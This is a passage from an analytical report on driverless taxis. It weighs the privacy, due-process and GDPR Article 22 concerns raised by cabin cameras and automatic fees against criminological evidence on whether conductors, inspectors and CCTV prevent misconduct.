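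Operators can reply that moving the work elsewhere still greatly reduces the total amount. A taxi needs a driver for every hour it is on the road, whereas the roughly 70 Remote Assistance workers on duty cover about 3,000 cars, or about 43 each. That ratio excludes the Rider Support team, depot staff, gig workers and fire crews. A fair comparison would count everyone's paid hours per ride, but the companies have not published enough data to do that.

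The moved work may also be safer. In Cohen and Felson's terms, a driver alone at night with strangers is both a guardian and a suitable target, and removing the driver removes that target. Cleaning is unpleasant, but cleaners get some protection. Moove, which runs Waymo's fleet in Miami, advertised for cleaners to handle vomit and blood with full protective equipment and training, and a former contractor said workers got extra pay for a shift that involved a biohazard. A ride-hailing driver whose passenger has been sick usually cleans the car alone and earns no fares until it is done.

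## The case against constant monitoring and automatic punishment

Privacy scholars and civil-liberties lawyers object to surveillance even where it works and costs less than a driver. A recording captures far more about a passenger than a driver would notice or remember. Automatic penalties add a second problem, because the operator takes the customer's money before anyone has proved that the customer did something wrong.

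### A glance and a recording

Schneier's comparison of a cabin camera to a driver's mirror overlooks the record that the camera keeps. Suppose a passenger cries on the way home from a hospital appointment. A driver may notice, offer a tissue and forget about it by the end of the shift. The passenger can see the driver looking and can look back. A camera records the whole ride, and the passenger cannot tell whether anyone is watching. The operator can link the video to a named account and search it months later for a purpose nobody had in mind during the ride.

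The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that every setting has its own norms for information, and that people keep their privacy when others gather and share information in ways that suit the setting. Nissenbaum (2007) lists the theory's key elements as contexts, informational norms, appropriateness, roles and principles, and gives the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples. Under this theory, a patient loses no privacy by showing a doctor a rash, but loses some if the doctor tells the patient's employer, even though the information is the same and the patient revealed it willingly.

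A taxi driver may see a passenger crying, comment and help, but would not normally report the tears to anyone with the passenger's name attached. Remote staff who open the cabin video to see what is wrong when a passenger faints are roughly following the taxi's norms, but engineers who use the same video to train a model are not. So the theory can permit a cabin camera and still condemn much of what an operator might do with the footage. Nissenbaum is harsher about surveillance of public places. She draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that each sphere of life has its own rules of justice, and concludes that such surveillance is unjust and even tyrannical.

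An operator could answer that a driverless taxi is more like a bus with CCTV, where passengers already accept recording, than like an ordinary taxi. The theory gives no quick way to decide which comparison is right. The experts who spoke to NPR agreed that the norms for driverless taxis, which began service in Phoenix in December 2018, are still unsettled. If norms come only from what people are used to, an operator could also create the norm that justifies recording everyone just by doing it for long enough. Critics therefore have to ask whether a new norm serves passengers, as well as whether passengers are used to it.

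### Consent in a cabin that feels private

Riders may not be aware of the monitoring during a trip, even if operators can say they accepted the privacy policy when they opened an account. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology at MIT, told NPR that it is unclear how far operators remind passengers of the monitoring as they get in, and that passengers most likely aren't told everything about how the company will use the data. An empty car also feels private, as Raicu remarked, so a rider who used a phone to agree to be recorded months earlier may not be thinking about it while crying in the back seat.

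A clearer policy would help only a little. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, objects that consent models assume people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. A rider who signed up last year could not have considered a use of the video that the company thought of this year. Nissenbaum would set firm limits, specific to each context, on what a company may collect, whom it may share the data with, and under what conditions. Under limits like these, a company could not use safety video as training data just because a rider had ticked a box.

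People outside a self-driving car haven't agreed to be monitored by it. *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins* (Li, Yu and Yang, 2026) cites a study in which 54% of pedestrians were willing to spend more than five minutes online opting out of identifiable data collection by these cars.

Acquisti goes further and challenges "the notion that people have to be monitored", since operators could install existing privacy-preserving technology. For the coffee spill, a photograph of the empty cabin between trips would show the stain without showing anyone. Assaults and medical emergencies are harder to handle this way. Software in the car could analyse the video and delete it after the ride unless it flagged something or a passenger pressed a button, but a passenger who reported an assault the next day might then find no footage. Replacing cameras with other sensors does not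 necessarily protect privacy better, because cabin sensors can also pick up heart and breathing rates, as Li and colleagues point out.

### Do watched people censor themselves?

Civil-liberties lawyers say surveillance has a chilling effect when it discourages people from doing things they are entitled to do. The effect is hard to measure because researchers have to count things people did not do. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, measured it using Wikipedia. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring online communications on a huge scale. Penney examined whether people then read fewer Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious.

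He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". They drew about 81 million views over the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney then fitted this model to the monthly totals:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since + error

Here "after" is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards, and "months since" counts the months from June 2013. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the sudden change in June, and β₃ is the change in the trend from then on.

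Penney excluded the article on Hamas, which had two very large spikes in views during fighting in Gaza. Views of the other 47 articles fell by 693,617 in June 2013, or just under 25%. Their traffic had been growing by about 41,000 views a month, but then began shrinking by about 26,000 a month.

Part of the drop was unrelated to terrorism, since traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same month. That leaves roughly 10% that Penney can attribute to surveillance. He therefore compared the 30 articles that raised the most privacy concerns with other groups of articles. Views of those 30 fell by about 26%, while views of articles about infrastructure fell by about 2% and views of the most popular articles did not fall significantly.

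The comparison with articles about domestic security agencies is less clear than Penney suggests. After he removed two outliers, traffic to those articles fell by about 19%. He describes the fall as not statistically significant, but his table lists a p-value of 0.010, which is significant by the threshold he uses. When he corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last, the fall shrank to 7% and was no longer significant. Traffic to the terrorism articles still fell by 25% after the same correction, so the main result holds.

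*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised the methodological care of Penney's study but noted that it counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so that move may explain some of the contrast between falling views of terrorism articles and rising views of the whole encyclopedia. But the move to phones is a poor explanation for a sudden drop in one month, and it should have reduced desktop views of the comparison articles too.

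Penney could not tell whether the missing readers found the same information elsewhere. His data also end in August 2014, so he could not test the common objection that people get used to surveillance and go back to their old habits. He asked 415 people, recruited online, how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average was 2.62 on a scale of 1 to 5, which he reads as a sign of avoidance, though it is below the midpoint.

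All this concerns reading and government spying, whereas a taxi passenger mostly has a company to worry about. In a study closer to the taxi case, Li and colleagues interviewed 18 car users aged 22 to 34 for about 100 minutes each and asked them to imagine trips that included a ride-hailing journey in a car full of sensors. Interviewees described shielding their phone screens and holding back in conversation. The researchers grouped this behaviour under the presence of companions, so some of it may have been meant to hide things from other people in the car.

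It is difficult for an operator to deter misconduct without also causing self-censorship, because both depend on riders remembering the camera. A bright sign saying the car is recording might stop some riders from vaping, but it might also stop a passenger from phoning a doctor.

### Paying first and arguing later

In an ordinary lawsuit, the side that wants money has to prove its case before it gets any. With automatic penalties, the operator charges the card first, emails a receipt and waits to see if the customer objects. The customer then has to show that somebody else made the mess, and the best evidence is a video that the operator holds.

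Many customers will not bother. Someone who cares only about money will contest a wrongful fee when

chance of winning × fee > cost of appealing

Suppose a customer is charged $50 for a stranger's mess and has a 40% chance of winning an appeal. The appeal is worth $20 on average, so if it takes an hour and the customer values that hour at more than $20, the customer pays the fee. Customers are therefore least likely to appeal small fees, and an operator could go on making the same mistake for a long time without hearing about it.

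*Technological Due Process*, by the American law professor Danielle Citron, describes how automation affects the usual legal protections. Due process requires government agencies to give people notice and a chance to be heard before deciding their cases, and the public can take part when agencies make general rules. Automated systems decide cases and make rules at the same time, and programmers inevitably alter the rules when they turn them into code. Suppose an operator's software treats any cloud of vapour above a certain density as smoking. That threshold is a rule that no rider ever saw, and it also decides every individual case. A passenger with a steaming cup of tea has no chance to explain before being charged. Citron proposes remedies including more transparent systems and a quality-control process that looks for errors without waiting for the affected people to argue their cases.

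Citron wrote about government agencies, and the US Constitution's guarantee of due process does not generally bind private companies. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extend the idea of due process to systems that score people. They argue that regulators should be able to test these systems for fairness and accuracy, and that people should have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorize them.

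Operators can reasonably argue that a hearing over a $50 fee would cost more than the fee, and that hotels and car-rental companies already charge for damage after the customer has left. A customer can also dispute a charge with the card issuer. But an operator that can close accounts can discourage disputes, and a rider who depends on the service may prefer to lose the $50. Sending the evidence with the bill and waiting a few days before charging the card would be a cheaper safeguard than a hearing.

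### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of software refusing an online credit application or rejecting job applicants without human involvement.

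A woman known in court papers as OQ brought the leading case after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender a negative score for her. The agency told OQ her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only its clients made decisions.

The CJEU, the EU's highest court, rejected that argument in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also wanted to ensure that OQ could get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not owe OQ one, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had reached the score.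 Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which protects people who have never heard of it. A company may make a solely automated decision only if

- it needs the decision to enter into or carry out a contract with the person,
- a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights, or
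- the person has given explicit consent.

If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The person can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

It is unclear whether a cleaning fee falls under Article 22. The court's broad idea of a decision probably covers it, but a $50 charge may not be significant enough, although a ban from a service that someone relies on to get to work might be. A company can also avoid making a solely automated decision by having a support worker look at the footage and make up their own mind. If the worker approves nearly everything the detector flags, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the detector's flag is itself the decision, though that case concerned two separate companies, not two steps inside one. Even where Article 22 applies,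 the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision do not require the company to hold off charging until an appeal is over.

In its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, the European Commission proposed to loosen these rules. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. It also objected that the proposal would make personal data easier to reuse for research, defined broadly enough to include commercial AI development. This matters for cabin video because the GDPR currently forbids companies from processing data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the member states' first compromise draft had dropped both the change to Article 22 and the wider definition of research.

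The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council still had to negotiate the final text, so the existing Article 22 remains in force. Separate EU rules cover people who work through platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers.

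### Software or a person watching

Article 22 is based on the assumption that people have reason to want a human involved. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments testing whether people react worse to monitoring by software than by a person.

In the first experiment, 107 people recalled being monitored by a person and by an AI. In the second, 157 students worked in groups on a video call, thinking up themes for a theme park. The researchers told some groups that a research assistant was monitoring them and others that an AI was. The "AI" was a video-call account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas, and the students then worked alone on attractions for the park. The third experiment, with 117 people, repeated this, but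 the human or AI monitor stayed in the call for the whole task and the message came in writing in both cases. In the fourth, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where a person or an algorithm analysed their calls, either to evaluate them or to help them improve.

| Experiment and measure | Human monitor | Algorithmic monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wish to resist (1–7) | 2.93 | 3.54 |
| 2. Share who criticised the monitoring | 6.6% | 30.9% |
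| 2. Ideas per person | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| 3. Share who criticised the monitoring | 0% | 11.7% |
| 3. Ideas per person | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| 4. Intention to quit when evaluated (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.20 |
| 4. Intention to quit when helped to improve (1–7) | 4.55 | 4.34 |

People felt less free under the algorithm in the first and third experiments, and again in the fourth when the purpose was to evaluate them. The difference in intention to quit was small and fell just short of statistical significance. When the purpose was to help people improve, the gap between human and algorithm disappeared. The researchers treat the drop in ideas as resistance, but feeling less free did not explain it statistically, and the students may just have been discouraged.

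Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect software to misread them because it cannot take their circumstances into account. They quote a student who tries "to become like a mannequin" during software-monitored exams. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden likewise argue that this loss of context affects whether online workers comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it. But people overestimate how well a human observer understands their intentions, so some of their trust in human monitors is misplaced.

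A cleaning fee is an evaluation, so these results suggest that riders would resent a fee from a detector more than the same fee from a driver. A spoken reminder to fasten a seat belt is closer to help than to evaluation. But none of the participants was breaking a rule, and most of those in the two laboratory experiments were students, so the size of the effect may differ in taxis.

Adding human reviewers can also reduce privacy. Schlund and Zitek cite earlier research in which people accepted tracking for their own development more readily when only software gave them feedback, because no person was judging them. A passenger who was sick in a car may want a human to check the fee but not want a stranger to watch the video.

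### The operators' reply

Operators can argue that staff never watch most footage. If staff can open a video only after a flag, a call or a complaint, most passengers will be watched by a person less than they were when there was a driver. This is a good argument as long as the triggers are narrow and the company sticks to them. Waymo's riders cannot check either, because the company is vague about when staff may review video. An operator could let riders check by logging every viewing and showing them the log for their own trips.

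Deleting footage quickly would make a recording more like a glance from a staff member. The GDPR lets companies keep identifiable data only as long as their purposes require, and Waymo's policy uses a similar test. How strictly this limits storage depends on the purpose. A company needs footage for only weeks to resolve a fee dispute, but it could keep footage indefinitely to improve its product. Deleting footage too early would also hurt customers who need it to contest a fee. An operator could delete most footage when the time for complaints runs out and keep only the footage of disputed trips until the appeals are over.

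The strongest part of the reply is that carriers have to look after their passengers. A company that cannot see into the car would find it hard to carry out the safety plan that California requires. Acquisti accepts that laws already impose duties to report or protect on carriers such as Waymo, but he told NPR he worries that companies could use those duties as a pretext for the "blanket, indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data". A duty to respond to emergencies can justify a camera that staff can switch to during a ride, but it is a much weaker justification for keeping an archive of ordinary rides, which the company can use to train models and the police can ask to see.

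## Do cameras prevent misconduct as well as staff do?

Keeping video of passengers is easier to justify if the cameras prevent misconduct, especially if they prevent as much as an attendant did. Criminologists have studied cameras for decades, mostly in streets, car parks and underground stations. There is less evidence on replacing staff, and it is older. Most of it comes from public transport in Britain and the Netherlands, where companies took conductors off vehicles to save money.

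### Manchester buses with and without conductors

The closest thing to a direct test is a small study of vandalism on Manchester buses, published in 1976 by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. A. Sturman did the fieldwork, and the results are a chapter of *Crime As Opportunity*, by Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues. The city's bus company was gradually replacing double-deckers that carried a driver and a conductor with ones that carried only a driver, so both kinds were running at the same time.

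Sturman inspected a random quarter of the double-deckers at two garages, 99 buses in all, over five evenings. Sturman scored holes, tears, scratches and writing on and around each seat from 1 to 3 by size. Scratches followed a different pattern from the other damage, perhaps because baskets and umbrellas caused many of them, so Sturman left them out of the final scores.

The average damage score per seat was:

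| Type of bus | Buses | Lower deck | Upper deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 48 | 0.22 | 5.12 |
| Conductor on about 80% of journeys | 22 | 0.12 | 2.47 |
| Conductor, entrance at the front | 12 | 0.23 | 2.70 |
| Conductor, entrance at the rear | 17 | 0.37 | 1.97 |

Upper decks on the driver-only buses had about twice as much damage as upper decks on the others, even though the driver-only buses were the newest and vandals had had the least time to damage them. The company fitted hard plastic seats only where vandalism was common, and it had fitted them to 12 of the 48 driver-only buses and to none of the others.

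Conductors spent most of their time downstairs and left the upper deck unsupervised for long periods, so much of their effect probably came from the chance that they would appear. Differences in damage between buses with different stair positions support this. The back seat had the most damage on every type of bus, but buses with stairs at the back had less damage there than other types, and the least damage upstairs overall. A vandal sitting near the stairs could be surprised by anyone coming up.

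The lower-deck figures are more relevant to a taxi. The lower deck had about as little damage with a driver working alone (0.22) as with a driver and conductor on buses with front entrances (0.23). Upstairs, where the driver could watch passengers only in a mirror, damage was more than 20 times as great. Schneier's comparison of a cabin camera to a driver's mirror is less reassuring about behaviour than about privacy, because the mirror seems to have worked well only with the driver nearby.

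Supervision does not explain all of the gap between the decks, because passengers choose where to sit. On 47 journeys in driver-only buses, Sturman estimated that 21% of upper-deck passengers were under 16, against 14% downstairs, and children took almost half the places on the back seat. These differences alone are far too small to explain a twentyfold gap. The comparison between upper decks is more reliable because it does not depend on who goes upstairs.

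That comparison has weaknesses too. Conductors tended to work particular routes, and although Mayhew and colleagues saw no reason to think those routes attracted fewer vandals, they did not check this. Sturman scored every bus without a second inspector to check the scores. All 99 buses had a driver, so the study measures the effect of losing a second employee, whereas a driverless taxi has no employee on board.

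Manchester's bus company put its vandalism bill at about £150,000 a year. Mayhew and colleagues suspected that driver-only buses might be cheaper only if the company left most of the damage unrepaired or fitted tougher seats. They wrote that bus companies would have to weigh the cost of bringing back conductors against that of tougher materials. The Manchester company kept to its policy of minimal staffing and was already trying out CCTV on upper decks.

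### Inspectors on Dutch trams

The Dutch government did put staff back on trams and metros. Public transport companies had begun removing conductors in 1963 and introduced ticket-stamping machines in 1966, and fare-dodging and vandalism grew. *Crime prevention that works* (van Andel, 1988) evaluates two measures that the transport minister announced in December 1984 for Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. On trams and metros, the companies hired about 1,200 young people, half of them previously unemployed, to check tickets, answer questions and discourage trouble. On buses, they added no inspectors but required passengers to board at the front and show the driver a ticket.

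The share of passengers without a valid ticket changed as follows:

| | Amsterdam | Rotterdam | The Hague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram | 17.7% to 9.0% | 5.8% to 3.7% | 13.7% to 9.5% |
| Metro | 23.5% to 6.5% | 4.0% to 2.6% | none listed |
| Bus | 9.2% to 1.7% | 3.8% to 1.3% | 14.1% to 2.4% |

The new boarding rule worked best, because everyone had to pass the driver. Driverless taxis have an equivalent, since riders need an account before they can order a car. Preventing fare-dodging is therefore one of the conductor's old jobs that software does well without cameras.

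On trams, the results depended on what the inspectors could do. In The Hague, they rode the whole route in pairs and could not fine anyone. A passenger without a ticket could buy one or get off. Fare-dodging fell at first but then stayed fairly high, because dodgers soon learned that a check cost them nothing extra. They could also see the inspectors through the window and wait for the next tram. In Amsterdam, where inspectors could fine people and turned up at random, fare-dodging fell much more.

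Passengers noticed the greatest improvement in safety on The Hague's trams and in Rotterdam's metro stations, where staff stayed in one place for longer. Across the three cities, the share of passengers who had seen someone attacked or harassed in the previous three months fell from 11% to 3%, and the share who had been victims themselves fell from 5% to 2%. The share who sometimes felt unsafe fell only slightly, from 27% before the change to 24% afterwards. Tram drivers reported as much aggression as before but said they felt less lonely.

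The best evidence on vandalism comes from two nearly identical Amsterdam tram lines. For three weeks, inspectors were on board 29% of the time on one line and never on the other, and cleaning took about 15% longer on the trams without inspectors. In Rotterdam, graffiti inside the staffed metro stations fell by roughly 30%, while graffiti on the outside walls stayed the same. The number of windows the city replaced at tram and bus shelters doubled over the same period, so some vandals may have moved to places without staff.

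Van Andel's study had no comparison city, and several other things changed at the same time. The companies replaced padded seats with hard polyester ones, and city governments ran their own campaigns against vandals. The first passenger survey took place after some of the changes had begun. The evaluators were the ministries and transport companies responsible for the programme, so they had some interest in its success.

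Even on these figures, the inspectors cost more than they recovered. They cost 49 million guilders a year and recovered between 14.5 and 16.5 million through extra fares, fines and lower repair bills. The state also saved about 21 million in unemployment benefits, which still left a gap of more than 11 million. The accounts leave out some benefits. For example, the share of passengers who regularly asked staff questions on board rose from 9% to 28%.

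### Cameras on the top deck

British bus companies tried cameras, the cheaper option. Go-Ahead Northern, which ran 700 buses in the north of England, was spending about £250,000 a year on repairing its driver-only double-deckers, and it blamed schoolchildren for much of the damage. Poyner's *Video Cameras and Bus Vandalism* describes how the company fitted one bus with two cameras in November 1985, one of which covered most of the upper deck. The driver chose when to record, usually as a noisy group got on.

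Staff checked the bus for damage after each run and watched the tape if they found any. They could usually work out a child's school from the uniform or the stop, and they took the tape to the head teacher. One father refused to believe that his daughter had written on a window in lipstick until he saw the recording, and then paid £25. The company reported that it never had to act against the same child twice, and that damage to the bus practically stopped after a few weeks.

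The company then fitted working cameras to a second bus at the depot and dummies to three more. It also invited school classes to ride on the video bus, go through the bus wash and watch themselves on tape. Staff told the children, falsely, that every bus had cameras. By May 1987 the depot, which ran about 80 buses, was repairing a third as many seats as a year earlier, and it had cut its cleaners from six to two. Poyner estimated that the effort cost about £20,000 and saved about £47,000 in a year.

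These results are better than the Dutch inspectors achieved, but the evidence is weaker. Repair records began only after the first video bus entered service, so there is no figure for the period before the cameras. Poyner also had no comparison depot, and the effect of the cameras can't be separated from that of the school visits and the television coverage, which included a programme called "TV trap for vandals". Poyner wondered whether children would eventually learn which buses had working cameras.

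Still, this scheme resembles surveillance in a driverless taxi more closely than most CCTV does. The company recorded passengers, checked the tape only when it found damage, then traced and billed the person responsible. Children behaved better even on buses without cameras, probably because they believed the company could find them.

### How to measure what a camera prevents

A depot with fewer repairs after it installs cameras might have had fewer repairs anyway. Researchers deal with this by counting offences before and after in two places, one that gets cameras and a similar one that doesn't. Welsh and Farrington (2008), in *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime*, used such counts for a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one average. Suppose two car parks have these thefts:

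| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Car park with cameras | a = 100 | b = 60 |
| Car park without cameras | c = 100 | d = 90 |

Welsh and Farrington measure the effect with a version of the odds ratio that they call the relative effect size:

relative effect size = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

If crimes fall from 100 to 60 in a car park with cameras and from 100 to 90 in one without, the ratio of the two changes is (100 × 90) ÷ (60 × 100) = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the cameras made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means crime rose more, or fell less, where the cameras were. A ratio of 1.5 means 33% fewer crimes (1 − 1 ÷ 1.5) than the change in the other car park would lead one to expect. The before-and-after fall in the car park with cameras is 40%, but that figure doesn't account for the 10% fall that happened without cameras.

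Each result also has a margin of error. The variance of the effect's natural logarithm is roughly

1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

so places with few crimes give unreliable answers. In the example the variance is about 0.048, and the 95% margin runs from a 2% rise in theft to a 57% fall. Welsh and Farrington widen the margins further, because crimes come in bunches and vary more than the formula assumes. When they average the studies, they give more weight to those with smaller variances.

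In the 11 months after Cambridge city centre got 30 cameras, police-recorded crime there fell by 14%. It fell by 27% in a shopping area without street cameras, so recorded crime in the city centre appears to have been about 18% higher than it would have been without the cameras. But in surveys, the share of people who had been insulted, threatened, assaulted or mugged rose by three percentage points in both areas, so the cameras may only have led people to report more crimes or police to record more of them.

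Cameras may also displace crime. If thieves move to the next street, crime falls near the cameras but not across the city, so researchers also count crimes in the neighbouring area. Sometimes crime falls there too, as it did on Poyner's buses without cameras. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

Regression to the mean is harder to rule out. Suppose a car park averages 50 thefts a year, but the number varies from 35 to 65. The owner is most likely to buy cameras after a year with 65. Thefts will probably fall to about 50 the next year, a 23% drop that the cameras did not cause. A comparison car park helps only if it too has just had an unusually bad year. If whatever caused the bad year is still there and getting worse, a before-and-after comparison can instead understate the cameras' effect.

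### Four decades of CCTV studies

Welsh and Farrington found 94 evaluations of CCTV. They could not obtain two and rejected 48, most of which had no comparison area. Many of the rejected studies had reported a fall in crime. Of the remaining 44, the 41 with enough data to average showed a 16% fall in crime, nearly all of it from car parks.

In 2019 Welsh and Farrington published an update with Eric Piza and Amanda Thomas that covered 76 studies. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a summary for British police, puts the new average at 13%. The two reviews compare like this:

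| Setting | 2008 review | 2019 review |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 51% fall (6 studies) | 37% fall (8 studies) |
| Residential areas | one 25% fall, one 25% rise | 12% fall (16 studies) |
| Public transport | 23% fall, not significant (4 studies) | not significant (4 studies) |
| City and town centres | 7% fall, not significant (20 studies) | not significant (33 studies) |
| Public housing | 7% fall, not significant (8 studies) | not significant (10 studies) |

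"Not significant" means that chance could easily explain a difference of that size. Only three of the 76 studies in the 2019 review showed a significant rise in crime. Displacement of crime was less common than sceptics had feared. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* reports that 6 of the 50 studies that tested for displacement found it, while 15 found a diffusion of benefits.

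The type of offence matters as much as the setting. Drug crimes fell by about 20% in places with cameras, and vehicle and property crimes by about 14%. For violence, the average effect across 29 studies was 1.05, too close to 1 (no change) to count as a benefit. For disorder it was 0.99, based on five studies. *CCTV* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023), an appraisal for a British charity that works on youth violence, gives a margin around the disorder figure that runs from a rise of about 18% to a fall of about 14%.

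Gaffney and colleagues still considered the 2019 review the best evidence available, but it scored "low" on a standard checklist for appraising reviews, partly because Piza and his co-authors had not assessed the risk of bias in each study. The College of Policing judged the review more favourably, as systematic enough to rule out most forms of bias. However, even a better method of averaging cannot correct flaws in the studies themselves, including bias from regression to the mean.

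All six car park schemes in the 2008 review combined CCTV with other measures, such as better lighting, fencing, new payment systems and security staff. In Hartlepool, car thefts fell by 59% in the covered car parks with cameras and by 16% in those without, a relative effect of about 2. The Hartlepool scheme included security staff, and its advantage shrank over time.

The London Underground results also don't separate the effect of cameras from that of staff. One of its two successful schemes included patrols by special police and Guardian Angels volunteers. Its evaluators thought robbery had probably stayed low because of "improved management and staffing of the system", including more station staff. In the 2019 review, cameras reduced crime by 34% when combined with several other measures and by about 8%, just short of statistical significance, when used alone.

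### Randomised trials and accidents of timing

The best protection against regression to the mean is to assign cameras at random. Where that isn't possible, researchers look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to crime, such as a slow permit office, determined who got a camera. SNS's *What is the effect of police interventions and surveillance cameras on crime* (2024), a Swedish review of both police presence and cameras, relies on the same approach.

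Alexandrie (2017), in *Surveillance cameras and crime*, found seven such studies, two of them randomised:

| Place | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 US shops | Randomised | Razor-blade theft fell by 73% |
| 100 commuter car parks, Washington DC | Randomised | No significant change |
| 19 street sites, San Francisco | Timing of installation | Property crime fell by about 30%; no significant change in overall violent crime |
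| 13 Swedish football stadiums | Timing of installation | Incidents of throwing objects onto the pitch fell by 64% |
| 100 Stockholm subway stations | Timing of installation | No significant change overall; 25% fall in the city centre |
| 277 street sites, Montevideo | Timing of installation | Crime fell by 28% |
| 587 street sites, Medellín | Timing of installation | Crime fell by 24%; no significant change in violent crime |

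These studies found nearly the opposite pattern across settings. Crime fell by about a quarter on streets, where the larger reviews had found little effect, but did not fall in car parks, which had accounted for most of the earlier success. Alexandrie suggests two explanations for the car park result. One is that guards or police watched the cameras live in most of the earlier schemes but not in Washington. The other is that the earlier studies overstated the effect because owners had installed cameras after unusually bad years.

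In *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Priks (2015) compared Stockholm subway stations that had cameras with stations still waiting for them. Cameras were installed at different times from 2006 onwards because some permits took longer. In the city centre, robbery fell by 60% and pickpocketing by 23%, while assaults and drug offences did not change significantly. About 15% of the prevented crime moved to nearby areas without cameras. Preventing one crime cost about $2,000. Suburban stations showed no improvement, and Priks suggests the cameras worked in the centre because guards and police were close enough to respond quickly.

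The seven studies disagree about whether cameras displace crime. According to Alexandrie, a 2016 working paper by Munyo and Rossi found that crime in Montevideo also fell in streets next to the ones with cameras, but rose elsewhere in the city by enough to cancel the whole benefit. Munyo and Rossi later wrote in *Police-monitored cameras and crime* that little was known in general about whether cameras reduce crime or move it.

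Of the seven studies, the shop trial comes closest to testing an unattended shop. It put dome cameras in the aisle in some stores but not others, and employees counted the razor blades that went missing. Allowing for the margin of error, the cameras were associated with a fall in missing blades of between about 60% and 81%. Alexandrie warns, however, that there were mistakes in the counting and that some stores may have dropped out in a way that biased the result. More importantly for autonomous services, the stores had staff, so a shoplifter who noticed the camera could expect someone in the building to come over. The trial therefore supports adding cameras to a shop with assistants, but it doesn't show how much an unattended shop would lose.

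### Who is at the other end

Cameras reduce crime more when someone is watching them. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to research on crime programmes, reports that in the 2019 review only active monitoring reduced crime significantly. Crime fell by about 15% with active schemes and about 2% with passive ones. In a 2020 follow-up, schemes operated by security staff had the largest effect.

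Gaffney and colleagues note that none of the British evaluations tested a passive scheme, and British schemes did better on average than foreign ones, with an 18% fall in crime. Some of the advantage of active monitoring may therefore reflect conditions in Britain, or in the period when it was installing most of its cameras. The San Francisco cameras reduced property crime without anyone watching live.

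People monitoring cameras also need a way to act on what they see. A study of 13 English schemes found that some operators who saw crimes happening could only dial 999, where their calls had no priority. Remote staff at a taxi company can do more, because they can speak into the car and end the ride, but they depend on the same emergency number when someone needs to intervene physically. Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial that combined live monitoring with police patrols, and concluded that the combination could achieve more than cameras alone, particularly against street crime.

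Live watching might matter most for violence, even though cameras have little effect on it on average. One British evaluation in several towns found that police recorded more violence after cameras arrived, while hospitals treated fewer injuries from it. The researchers' explanation was that operators noticed fights sooner and police arrived before anyone was badly hurt. If they are right, police records understate how much cameras help victims. The cameras would have shortened fights rather than prevented them, which is closer to the driver's job of helping than to deterrence.

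Alexandrie considers it at least as plausible that the difference comes from planning. Pickpockets plan their thefts and can take cameras into account, while people who hit someone in anger mostly don't. Priks's results fit this explanation, since cameras reduced robbery and pickpocketing but not assault.

### From car parks to cabins

Spills and food smears on a taxi seat would fit best under disorder, if they fit any category in these reviews, and cameras had no measurable effect on disorder. That result is only weak evidence about taxis because it comes from five studies of public places, and most spills are accidents that no penalty would deter.

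Cameras have had good results in car parks, but these may not carry over to taxis. One argument for cameras is that a taxi cabin is enclosed, like a car park, and one camera sees most of it. Better coverage does seem to help. The College of Policing cites English research in which schemes with better coverage reduced crime more. But the likely offender in a taxi is the customer, whereas a thief in a car park is a stranger who steals from an absent owner and can choose another car park. The Washington trial also makes it doubtful that enclosure explains the good results in car parks.

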